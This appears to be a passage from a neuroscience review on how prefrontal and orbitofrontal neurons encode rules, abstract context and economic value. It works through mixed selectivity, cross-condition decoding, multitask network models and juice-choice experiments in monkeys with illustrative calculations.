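Counting rule neurons and picture neurons works only if most neurons respond to one thing, and many do not. In the 2001 recordings, another 34 percent responded mainly to a single cue, for example to the blue background but not to the juice, though both meant "match". Such a neuron may respond only to the colour blue, or it may have mixed selectivity, combining the rule with the sense that conveyed it. Miller and Fusi (2013) argue that neurons with mixed selectivity make possible some tasks that specialized neurons cannot support alone.

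They illustrate this with an *exclusive-or* problem, in which the right response depends on two facts together and on neither alone. The lever task has the same structure. Suppose neuron R fires under the match rule, neuron S fires when the two pictures are the same, and neuron M fires only when both are true:

| Rule | Pictures | R | S | M | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | Release |
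| Match | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hold |
| Nonmatch | Same | 0 | 1 | 0 | Hold |
| Nonmatch | Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | Release |

A simple readout neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and triggers a release if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. With only R and S as inputs, the two release rows require $w_R + w_S > \theta$ and $0 > \theta$, which add up to $w_R + w_S > 2\theta$. The two hold rows require $w_R \le \theta$ and $w_S \le \theta$, which add up to $w_R + w_S \le 2\theta$, so no weights can satisfy all four rows. With M as a third input, weights of −1, −1 and 2 for R, S and M produce totals of 0, −1, −1 and 0, and a threshold of −0.5 gives the right response in all four rows.

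M helps because its response is nonlinear. A neuron whose firing was just the sum of R and S would also be mixed, but it would not let the readout compute anything new.

*Dimensionality* is a geometric description of the same advantage. Each row of the table is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. With R and S alone, the four points are the corners of a flat square. A simple readout divides them with a straight line, which can produce 14 of the 16 possible ways of assigning "release" and "hold" to the points. It cannot produce the exclusive-or or its opposite. Adding M lifts one corner out of the square's plane, so the points span three dimensions, and dividing them with a plane can produce all 16 assignments. The number of possible assignments doubles with each new situation. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) therefore emphasize how many different responses a simple readout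 can produce from a high-dimensional population.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in prefrontal recordings from monkeys doing a memory task. The neurons responded to diverse nonlinear mixtures of task variables, and the population's activity was high-dimensional. The population still carried information about each aspect of the task after the analysis removed individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. This could happen in the lever task if one neuron fired when the pictures were the same and another fired when the correct response was "release". Neither would fire more under one rule on average, so a count of rule-selective neurons would miss both. Together they would still identify the rule, because if the pictures are the same and the correct response is "release", the rule must be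 "match". A weighted sum of these two neurons' activity would not be enough to extract the rule.

When the monkeys made errors, dimensionality collapsed. In the example, losing M would leave the rule and the pictures fully readable, but a simple readout could no longer recover the correct response. An animal could therefore fail even though its brain still held every relevant fact. However, the finding is a correlation, and a lapse of attention might reduce dimensionality and separately cause the error.

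Mixed selectivity also occurs outside the PFC. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found nonlinear mixing in the posterior parietal cortex, though less often than in the dorsolateral PFC. In mice, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports exclusive-or information in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that contributes to navigation. The amount per cell was 86 percent lower when the mice turned the wrong way, a larger drop than in the primary visual cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) describes specialized prefrontal neurons in monkeys, which responded only to a number or only to a decision, alongside mixed ones.

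### How context changes which evidence counts

A rule can also determine which evidence an animal uses. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys a noisy display of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour. Colour and motion signals both reached the PFC in either context, so the irrelevant feature was not blocked before it got there.

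Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, one whose units feed back onto each other, on a version of the task and found that it reproduced the main features of the recordings. The network's activity settles along a line, and its position on the line represents the evidence gathered so far. Each bit of evidence pushes the activity off the line, and it then relaxes back. How far along the line it lands depends on the push $u$ and on a *selection vector* $s$ that changes with context:

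$$\Delta = s \cdot u.$$

Suppose a burst of rightward motion gives a push of (1, 0) and a burst of red gives a push of (0, 1). If the selection vector is (1, 0) in the motion context, motion shifts the decision by 1 and colour shifts it by 0. If the vector is (0, 1) in the colour context, motion shifts the decision by 0 and colour shifts it by 1. The pushes are the same in both contexts, and only their lasting effect differs.

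In this account the PFC itself selects the relevant input, whereas in Miller and Cohen's it sends bias signals that act on pathways elsewhere. The rule lies partly in how the whole circuit responds to input, so there need not be a distinct set of cells that stands for "report colour". The network shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that monkeys use it. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, later used a different analysis and also found that prefrontal activity encodes context, decisions and both relevant and irrelevant evidence.

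Neurons can also distinguish whole tasks. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area linked to attention and eye movements, while two monkeys did two attention tasks and a memory task. One pattern of activity separated attention from memory, and another separated the two attention tasks. Some of the information about location was independent of the task, and some changed with it. But the monkeys refused to go back to the attention tasks after the memory task, so the memory task always came last in a session. Some of the difference between memory and attention might reflect tiredness or time elapsed in the session.

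### Broad rules and local specialities

A rule signal could be present throughout a brain region even if the region's parts do different jobs. Basile, Gerbella and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas*, mapped the ventrolateral PFC of two monkeys with this possibility in mind. They recorded 3,045 neurons in the main task, in which a cue signaled whether the monkey should grasp an object or refrain. In two other tasks, the monkey only watched pictures or videos.

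Decoders could distinguish "grasp" from "refrain" in all six areas that Basile and colleagues compared. Responses to pictures and videos were strongest towards the back, especially in an area called caudal 12r, which receives heavy input from the inferior temporal cortex. Activity related to making or withholding the grasp was strongest further forward, especially in middle 46v, which has strong links to parietal and premotor cortex. A decoder trained on middle 46v activity from when the object appeared also worked on activity from when the monkey responded, so the area maintained a fairly stable code for what the monkey was going to do.

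"Rule" has a narrower meaning here than in the lever task, because each cue always called for the same behaviour. A decoder that separates the two conditions may therefore be reading the cue or the planned action. Wallis and colleagues had separated the rule from the behaviour, since either rule could lead to either response. Similarly, Basile and colleagues use "behavioural goal" to mean grasping or refraining, not a particular reward. Their map is good evidence of specialization within the PFC, but weaker evidence that an abstract rule is present throughout it.

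Ding, Tomsick and colleagues (2025), in *Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations*, recorded from several brain regions at once while a rule changed. Four rats ran a three-armed maze. Under one rule, the middle arm was "home", and the rats had to alternate between the left and right arms between visits to it. Under the other rule, the left arm was home. Nothing signalled a switch, so the rats had to work it out from whether they were rewarded.

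The recordings covered the medial PFC, dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. After the rule switched, decoders gradually became able to identify the new rule from activity in both the medial PFC and the hippocampus. Over the same trials, the dopamine neurons' firing came to predict reward correctly under that rule. The rats changed their routes a few trials later. The prefrontal code was more consistent across rats than the hippocampal code.

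This timing suggests a coordinated change across a network, but it doesn't show which region, if any, leads. The dopamine signal reflected expected reward and did not itself encode the rule. Ding and colleagues estimated the rats' strategy from blocks of 20 trials, so the short lag before behaviour changed is approximate.

### From rule cells to a store of goals

These recordings are evidence against localized rules, if "localized" means confined to the PFC. Rule signals also appear in premotor cortex, striatum and hippocampus, and in well-trained monkeys they appear first in premotor cortex. The recordings are still consistent with the weaker claim that regions differ in how strongly they signal a rule and in what other information they combine it with.

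Recordings of this kind provide less evidence about how rules are stored. In the lever task, a neuron signals "match" for a couple of seconds after a cue. Between trials the monkey still knows what the blue background means, and that knowledge is presumably stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, which electrodes do not measure. The connections that produce the signal could be in a different place from the neurons that carry it.

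The rule cells have one property that a general store would need. They respond the same way whether a taste or a colour signals the rule, and whichever pictures are shown, so the brain reuses one representation across those conditions. But the recordings come from a single task, which the monkeys had practised for months, over tens of thousands of trials. That much training may have shaped the cells. Nobody tested what a "match" neuron did when the monkey was foraging or choosing between juices. With mixed selectivity, it could easily have had an unrelated role there.

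In the lever task, the monkey also worked for the same juice under both rules, so its goal stayed constant. This let Wallis and colleagues exclude reward as an explanation, which supports the claim that "match" neurons encode the rule, but it also means the task can't show whether they encode goals. To find a general goal store, an experimenter would have to vary the desired outcome separately from the rule, record the same neurons during several unlike tasks, and test whether the code for a goal carried over between them.

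## What changes when a rule must be generalized

Many prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of variables, so single neurons are a poor guide to whether the code for a rule carries over from one situation to another. The part of the code that stays the same may be visible only across a population. Neuroscientists therefore look for it with decoders. Some now also record from the first day of training to see what happens to the code when an animal has to apply a rule to something new.

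### The cross-condition test

Experimenters usually test a decoder on new trials from the conditions they trained it on. In a cross-condition test, they test it on conditions left out of training. Researchers had already done this for one variable at a time. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a general measure of whether a population represents a variable in an *abstract* format.

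Miller and Cohen's pedestrian offers a simple case. Courellis (2025), in a doctoral thesis, describes a pedestrian who has to know which side traffic drives on, in cities and in the countryside alike. Suppose two neurons fire at these rates at four crossings:

| Crossing | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, city | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| France, city | 5 | 7 | 3 |
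| England, countryside | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| France, countryside | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the city crossings, neuron 1 fires 4 more in England and neuron 2 fires 2 less, so a decoder trained only on these crossings gives the neurons weights of 2 and −1 and sets its cut-off at 8, halfway between the two city scores. It also classifies both countryside crossings correctly, although it wasn't trained on them. The country is therefore represented in an abstract format, even though both neurons also respond to the setting. The setting is represented abstractly too, since neuron 1 plus twice neuron 2 comes to 19 at both city crossings and 9 at both countryside crossings.

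Now suppose each of four neurons fires at only one crossing. A decoder trained on all four crossings can still tell the countries apart perfectly, by adding the activity of the two English neurons and subtracting that of the two French ones. But a decoder trained only in cities learns nothing about the countryside neurons, so it has to guess in the countryside. The decoder trained on all four crossings would score 100 percent on either code, so its score would not show which code the neurons use.

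Bernardi and colleagues also compare the directions in which activity changes. In the table, going from France to England changes activity by (4, −2) in both the city and the countryside. These changes are parallel, which gives the highest possible *parallelism score*. When each crossing has its own neuron, the two changes are at right angles and the score is zero.

Abstract codes tend to be low-dimensional, but they don't have to be. With only these two neurons, a simple readout can't solve an exclusive-or such as "English city or French countryside", as in the match and nonmatch example. It can if we add a third neuron that fires at a rate of 2 in English cities and is otherwise silent. The decoder trained in cities now uses weights of 2, −1 and 1 with a cut-off of 9, and it still classifies the countryside correctly, with scores of 13 and 3. A population can therefore be abstract enough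 to generalize and still support many different responses.

### A context that monkeys had to infer

Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to two monkeys doing a task with a hidden context. On each trial the monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning, which reversed the correct action for every image and changed which images led to reward. The monkeys nearly always got the first image after a switch wrong. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had apparently learned that the correct actions for all four images change together.

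The recordings covered 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral PFC and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. In the second or so before an image appeared, all three areas represented the context in an abstract format. All three also carried information about the monkey's previous action, but in the hippocampus that information was not abstract.

Once the image appeared, a decoder could still read the context from the dorsolateral PFC with about 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy in the cross-condition test fell to chance. Within about a second, the region had lost the shared format while keeping the information. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the monkey has to combine context and image nonlinearly to choose an action, which could break up the format. Because a region's format can change this quickly, a single measurement is not enough to describe the region as a store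 of abstract rules.

Bernardi and colleagues also found that cross-condition accuracy for context was lower on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake, by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by a similar amount on average, about 5 to 7 points, but these estimates were much noisier and the falls were not significant. The mistakes could therefore come from a loss of format without a loss of information, or the monkeys' brains may have held less information about the context on those trials.

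The monkeys had seen all eight combinations of image and context many times, so the held-out conditions were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume that generalizing across familiar conditions is a good proxy for generalizing to new ones. They recorded only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so they could not tell when the abstract format arose.

### Learning an exclusive-or from the first session

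Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded prefrontal activity in two macaques as they learned a task they had never seen. The animals saw a blue or green circle, then a square or a diamond. Blue followed by a square led to reward, as did green followed by a diamond. The other two pairings did not, so reward depended on the exclusive-or of colour and shape. The shape could also be narrow or broad, but its width did not affect reward.

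The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Wójcik and colleagues measured learning by how often they looked away early, which ended the trial. Over the sessions, the monkeys increasingly ended unrewarded trials early and completed rewarded ones. They were slower to adjust when the colour had changed since the previous trial than when the shape had, which suggests that they used the colour as a cue for how to interpret the shape.

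Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in the lateral PFC and divided the sessions into four stages. In the first stage, decoders could read the colour, the shape and the rewarded combination from the neurons' activity. By the fourth, decoding of the colour, the shape and the shape's width had fallen, while decoding of the combination had not changed. The average decoding accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight types of trial into equal halves also fell. The first principal component, the pattern of activity that captures the most variation between conditions, rose from 46.6 percent of that variation to 58.1 percent. The population's activity had become lower-dimensional, although much of the variation still lay outside this component.

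Changes in individual neurons fit this. Early on, their preferences for colour, shape and combination looked like random mixtures. Later, they moved toward what Wójcik and colleagues call a *minimal* pattern, in which neurons respond to the combination and little else. The researchers showed mathematically that this pattern solves the task with the least total firing. Simulated networks also developed it when they were penalized for firing, and kept random mixtures when they were not. However, these networks received the combination ready-made as an input, so the simulation helps explain why irrelevant signals fade, but not how neurons come to compute the combination.

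Decoding of the combination also became more abstract with learning, but the monkeys could predict reward from the combination, so a decoder that seems to detect the rule might be detecting the expectation of reward. Wójcik and colleagues addressed this with a reanalysis of older data and a new experiment. The older recordings came from four monkeys, before and after they learned to report whether two shapes matched. Although correct "match" and "nonmatch" reports both earned reward, activity still moved toward the minimal pattern.

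### The same rule with new colours

In the second experiment, the same two monkeys saw two more colours, pink and khaki, mixed in with blue and green. One of the new colours meant the same as blue, and the other meant the same as green. Wójcik and colleagues call this meaning the "context", so blue and its new counterpart share a context. They analysed the half second before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

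At first, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not distinguish the new pair in the same way. The correlation between a neuron's context preference for the old colours and its preference for the new ones was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero, but it rose to 0.37 by the last stage. A decoder trained to read the context from the old colours also became better at reading it from the new ones, and eventually did about as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same pair. Decoding within a pair was equally good throughout, which suggests that the information about context was there from the beginning and that learning changed its format.

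At the same time, it became harder to decode whether a colour belonged to the old pair or the new one. Decoding of the context did not weaken, which suggests that the brain's responses were reorganized around what mattered in the task. If growing familiarity with the colours had weakened the brain's responses to them in general, decoding of the context should have weakened too.

The code for shape changed in a similar way. The correlation between neurons' preferences with the old colours and with the new ones rose from 0.15 to 0.48. The code for the rewarded combination, by contrast, carried over to the new colours almost at once and did not improve. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the shapes, which were the same in both sets. But the old objection applies here too, because a general signal that reward is coming would also carry over at once.

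The monkeys benefited from what they had learned before. In their first three sessions with the new colours, they gave up on unrewarded trials more selectively than in their first three sessions of the original task. The shared code for context was still weak at this point and took weeks to develop fully, so the early benefit could just as well have come from the code for the combination or from familiarity with the sequence of events in a trial.

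Some of the limits come from the recording method. Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes before each session, so they compared different neurons at different stages and never followed one cell as it changed. They pooled neurons from both monkeys and different days into artificial populations. The monkeys also did not choose between actions, and a code for "this pairing leads to reward" might be organized differently in an animal that has to act on it.

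The fall in dimensionality may also depend on training with a single task, since Rigotti and colleagues had found high dimensionality in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues point out that experimenters often teach a task in parts, or make a feature relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others, which makes that feature worth retaining. In their own task, by contrast, the shape's width never mattered. They suggest that an animal with several conflicting tasks might keep a high-dimensional code to prevent interference.

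### People who worked out the context, and rats that tested rules

Human recordings allow a comparison that is impossible in monkeys, because an experimenter can tell a person the rule. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) used a task much like Bernardi's with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The correct response to each image (left or right) and its reward (5 or 25 cents) depended on a context that the patients could not see. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' summary of the work, they recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas across 17 patients.

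Patients' hippocampal neurons represented both the context and the images in an abstract format only when the patients had learned to infer the context. The format was similar in patients who received verbal instructions and those who learned by trial and error, so it doesn't require weeks of practice with reward. The slow change in Wójcik's monkeys therefore seems less likely to be a general requirement for abstraction, though the tasks, species and brain areas differ.

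In the patients, only the hippocampus had this format, and the medial frontal cortex, amygdala and ventral temporal cortex did not. In monkeys, Bernardi and colleagues had also found abstract codes for context in two prefrontal areas. The species may differ, but the patients had also practised far less than the monkeys, and clinical needs determined where their electrodes went. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* reports signs of a shared format in that region, though for position in a structure rather than for a rule. In this imaging experiment, people learned how objects were connected in two separate networks. Activity in the region depended on how far apart two successive objects were in the abstract layout, even when they came from different networks.

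An abstract format can also coexist with fairly specialized neurons. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports that some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, responded to a picture and others to the question people had to answer about it. The two groups were largely separate, and each group's response generalized across the variable the other responded to. Only 50 neurons responded to particular pairings of picture and question.

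Behaviour can show abstraction too. In *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (Bähner, Popov and colleagues, 2025), rats chose between two levers, each with a light and a loudspeaker above it. One of eight rules was in force, such as "choose the lit side", "choose the silent side" or "alternate". Four features could matter: the light, the sound, the last choice and the last outcome. A rat that learned the right action for each combination separately would have to learn $2^4 = 16$ situations, and should improve gradually.

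Instead, performance typically jumped from poor to good within about one trial. Before the jump, the rats followed one simple strategy after another, for about 14 trials each, and tried a median of seven of the eight. They turned their heads toward the light or the loudspeaker when they took up a strategy that depended on it. Rats did the same when Bähner and colleagues handed out rewards at random, so a strategy did not have to pay off for a rat to try it. (The analysis could not assign about 36 percent of trials to any strategy.)

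Decoders could read information related to these strategies from prefrontal activity in both rats and humans. This information could help explain the rats' sudden improvement, because a rule like "choose the lit side" already covers every position of the light and every sound. But this evidence concerns a set of rules within one apparatus, so it does not show that the prefrontal code for a rule would carry over to a different kind of task.

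Tafazoli and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*. They trained monkeys to switch between three tasks that shared parts. In two of the tasks, the monkeys judged colour but reported it with different eye movements. A *subspace* is a set of directions in the space of possible population activity, like the direction for "country" in the pedestrian example. Information about colour occupied the same subspace in both colour tasks, and tasks with the same responses shared a subspace for those responses. The brain could assemble a task by routing information from a shared sensory subspace to a shared motor one. It therefore reused subspaces across tasks and not only across stimuli, although the tasks were closely related and the experimenters had designed them to share components.

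### Networks trained on several tasks

Experimenters can control everything an artificial network has learned, which they cannot do with an animal's brain. *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang et al., 2019) found that when single recurrent networks were trained on 20 tasks, their units formed clusters specialized for particular processes. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll et al., 2024) showed that such networks reuse patterns of dynamics. For example, they used the same mechanism to remember a direction in several tasks.

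Bernardi and colleagues showed how training can produce an abstract format. They trained a network to look at handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into equal halves, and a decoder could read almost any of them from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two splits that the network had to report passed the cross-condition test. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) showed more generally that networks that had to make many different classifications of the same inputs tended to develop abstract codes for the variables behind them. These networks could then learn related tasks from few examples.

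Networks can also develop an abstract code for something they never have to report. Bernardi and colleagues trained networks by reinforcement learning on a simulated version of their monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of the training runs, the networks represented the hidden context in an abstract format, even though it was neither an input nor an output. Longer training may matter too. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* found that networks that took longer to learn a task developed a stronger signal for its rule than for the shapes on the screen. The slower of two monkeys had a similar pattern, but there were no recordings from the monkeys' training to confirm that longer training was the reason.

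The most relevant recent model for value is Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*. It is a recurrent network of 256 units, 80 percent excitatory and 20 percent inhibitory, that learns by reinforcement to choose between offers of different goods. An offer's value is

$$V = \rho \times q \times p,$$

where $q$ is the quantity, $p$ the probability of receiving it and $\rho$ the worth of one unit of the good. The network receives $q$ and $p$ as inputs, but has to learn $\rho$ from rewards. Battista and colleagues trained 20 such networks on five tasks: a choice between two quantities, the same choice with uncertain outcomes, a choice between bundles of goods, a choice among three goods, and a choice between two offers shown one after the other.

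To test generalization, they trained ten more networks on uncertain offers in which quantity and probability never varied together. They then tested the networks on the full range of offers, including combinations absent from training. The networks still chose well, and their accuracy fell only slightly. A made-up example shows why this is informative. Suppose the goods are equally valuable, and one offer is 10 units with a probability of 0.2 while the other is 5 units with a probability of 0.6. The expected amounts are 2 and 3, so the second offer is better. A network that scaled quantity to a maximum of 1 and added it to probability would score the offers 1.2 and 1.1 and choose the first.

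Battista and colleagues call the result conclusive evidence for a multiplicative strategy. It rules out simple addition, but a network that added the logarithms of quantity and probability would rank all offers exactly as multiplication does. Their claim that the networks learned something functionally equivalent to multiplication is therefore safer. The test also used familiar goods, and only the combinations of quantity and probability were new.

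The networks' preferences were in their input connections, while the comparison of offers depended on the recurrent connections. Battista and colleagues trained 50 networks with different values of $\rho$ for one good. The average strength of the input connections that carried the good's quantity accounted for 84 percent of the variation in how much the networks valued it. When they removed the connections between the recurrent units, information about value remained but the networks could no longer choose. In the model, a lasting preference is a set of connection strengths, and the activity that represents value exists only while an offer is present.

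The five tasks shared only some of the network's units. Silencing one cluster of units impaired all five tasks. Silencing a second mainly impaired the choice between successive offers, which requires memory, and silencing a third mainly impaired the choice among three goods. Within the model, this meets the standard for a centralized representation better than any of the decoding results in animals, because several kinds of choice used the same units and depended on them. Networks trained only on the three-way choice could also do the two simplest tasks without further training, but networks trained only on the simplest could not handle successive offers.

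But Battista and colleagues built in much of what they found. The rewards for all goods were on one scale, because $\rho$ turns every good into the same kind of number. The networks also had an extra output, a *critic*, trained to predict future reward. It serves as the baseline $b$ in the two-option policy learner, but it takes its input from the same recurrent units that choose the action, so those units were directly trained to represent value. Hayden and Niv could accept every result and still deny that brains work this way. The model shows that a circuit trained to use a common currency can apply it to offers it has never seen. It doesn't show that a circuit would develop a common currency without being given the scale.

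### Why a shared format is not yet an objective

The digit network was trained to label digits correctly, but nothing inside it had to represent that aim. The objective existed only in the training procedure, as the error that Bernardi and colleagues set out to reduce. The network represented oddness and size in an abstract format because reducing the error depended on them. Reversing its output weights would make it label every digit wrongly from the same code. An abstract format is evidence of which distinctions were useful during training, but those distinctions could serve many different objectives.

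The same holds for the animals and patients. A monkey that knows the context knows which action will bring a reward, much as a pedestrian who knows the country knows where to look. This knowledge does not make the monkey want the reward or the pedestrian want to cross. As in the lever task, the kind of outcome stayed the same. Bernardi's monkeys worked for liquid in both contexts, and Courellis's patients earned money in both.

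The test also covers only the recorded neurons. Wójcik and colleagues reported only on the lateral PFC, so their results cannot show whether other regions reorganized earlier or in the same way. None of these experiments on animals or people silenced the neurons with the shared format to see whether generalization failed.

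## Recordings of value in orbitofrontal neurons

Experiments on economic choice vary the reward instead of the rule. In the most influential ones, a monkey chooses between two juices while electrodes record from its orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Neither choice is correct, so the monkey has to choose by preference.

### An exchange rate between two juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys two juices in amounts that varied from trial to trial. Juice A is the one the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal. Suppose a monkey chooses between one drop of A and various amounts of B:

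| Drops of B on offer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the monkey chooses B | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

The monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B, so one drop of A is worth three of B to this monkey. The rate differs between sessions. In one session, a drop of A was worth four drops of B, and in another it was worth only 1.9. If value grows in proportion to volume, experimenters can use the rate to express every offer in drops of B.

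Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells. *Offer value* cells vary their firing with the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. *Chosen value* cells follow the value of whatever the monkey chooses. *Chosen juice* cells signal which juice it chose, regardless of the amount. At a rate of three to one, the cells would track these quantities:

| Offer | Choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
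|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 2 A or 3 B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | A |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |

The chosen value cells are the best evidence here for a common currency. In the last two rows, the monkey takes either two drops of A or six of B, and a chosen value cell fires equally for both. A cell that tracked volume or flavour would fire differently for the two. Offer value cells are weaker evidence, because within a session the value of juice B rises with the number of drops. A cell that seems to encode the value of B might just encode how much B is on offer.

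The value signals did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes. This seems to vary between species. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports matching groups of cells in mice, but their code was spatial, so a cell might track the value of whatever was offered on one side.

A common currency should cover unlike goods as well as fairly similar ones such as juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, review recordings in which monkeys traded the quantity of juice against delay or physical effort. In one experiment, by Karli Watson and Michael Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and activity in the OFC followed the value implied by this trade-off. *Neuronal activity in dorsal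 anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares the OFC with the upper anterior cingulate cortex in the same animals. Cells in the OFC encoded offer values that took the cost of the action into account, while the cingulate cells did not appear to encode offer values at all.

Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Economic Choices under Simultaneous or Sequential Offers*, concluded that monkeys use the same neural circuit whether they see two offers together or one after the other. In Battista's networks, however, choices between successive offers depended on an extra cluster of units.

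### Changing the alternative

If value belongs to the option itself, it should stay the same when the alternative changes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested this in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2007) with three juices, mixing trials of A against B, B against C and A against C. Cells that encoded the value of one juice typically responded to it in the same way whichever juice was the alternative, a property called *menu invariance*.

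A chooser who always takes the option with the higher menu-invariant value cannot have circular preferences like those of the flat-hunter who used the priority heuristic, because no fixed set of values could produce them. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance is why people and animals usually choose transitively.

An animal could choose transitively without menu-invariant cells, so transitive choices don't imply that it has them. But menu invariance is a difficulty for Hayden and Niv, who doubt that the brain holds a value belonging to the option itself. Some cells come close to representing such a value for familiar juices. It is unclear whether they would do so when preferences are inconsistent. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that economists can design choices in which people's preferences systematically form cycles, and that the limits of menu invariance had yet to be explored.

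### Changing the range

The same person may choose between ice creams in the afternoon and between cars in the evening. A neuron can fire only so fast, so if it used one fixed scale for both, all the ice creams would produce nearly the same response. Orbitofrontal cells avoid this by *range adaptation*. They spread their firing rates over whatever range of values is currently on offer. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) gives a formula for this, which in slightly different notation is

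$$r = r_0 + k\,\frac{V}{R}.$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate, $r_0$ is a baseline, $V$ is the value, $R$ is the range of values in the current context and $k$ is the cell's span of firing rates. Across 937 offer value responses, $k$ did not differ significantly between contexts with values of $R$ from 2 to 10.

Suppose a cell has a baseline of 5 spikes per second and a span of 20 spikes per second. When values range from 0 to 2, a value of 1 produces 15 spikes per second. When they range from 0 to 10, a value of 1 produces 7 and a value of 5 produces 15. A decoder trained in the first context would therefore decode a value of 5 in the second as 1. It would still rank the options correctly, but it would get their magnitudes wrong because the cell's firing rate does not represent value on a fixed scale across contexts.

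Within a context, a cell's firing rises linearly with value, so it reflects how much better one offer is than another, not just which one is better. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai use this to reinterpret earlier recordings by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, which had seemed to show neurons encoding only which of two rewards the animal preferred. Cells adapt partly from one trial to the next, but full adaptation seems to need at least 10 to 20 trials. This slow adjustment helps explain how the same cells can be menu invariant, because when the experimenter mixes the pairs of juices from trial to trial, the alternative keeps changing while the overall range stays much the same.

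Range adaptation would distort choices if nothing corrected for it. Suppose again that one drop of A is worth three of B, and that offers run from 0 to 2 drops of A and from 0 to 6 of B. One drop of A then drives the A cells to half their span, and three drops of B do the same for the B cells. If the offers of A now run up to 4 drops and the A cells adapt, one drop of A drives them to only a quarter of their span, which 1.5 drops of B would match. If choices depended on a simple comparison of the two firing rates, the monkey would choose as if one drop of A were worth only 1.5 of B, although its tastes had not changed.

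According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range of offers did not affect the monkeys' preferences, so the decision circuit must correct for the neurons' adaptation. For example, later neurons could give the cells for juice A twice as much weight when those cells' response to each drop halves. If so, the exchange rate between the juices depends on connection strengths as well as firing rates, and a recording of firing rates would capture only part of what determines it.

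### Sweetness and probability on separate bars

In the juice-choice task, a monkey has no obvious way to compare flavours without considering how much each juice is worth. In many other choices, the options can be compared one attribute at a time. A person choosing between two flats, for example, can compare their rents and their sizes. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, built a task in which monkeys could compare options this way. Each option had two bars, one showing the sweetness of the drink and the other the probability of receiving it. Both attributes had five levels, with probabilities from 30 to 70 percent. An eye tracker recorded which bar the monkey was looking at.

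The colour of a bar told the monkey whether taller meant better or worse. Bars with opposite meanings are harder to compare because their heights can't be compared directly, so the monkeys' mistakes gave evidence of which bars they were comparing. On trials where one option was better in both sweetness and probability, the monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars had opposite meanings and the two probability bars did too. They did no worse when the sweetness and probability bars within each option had opposite meanings. Their eyes also moved more often between bars showing the same attribute than between the bars of one option. Both results suggest that the monkeys at least partly compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

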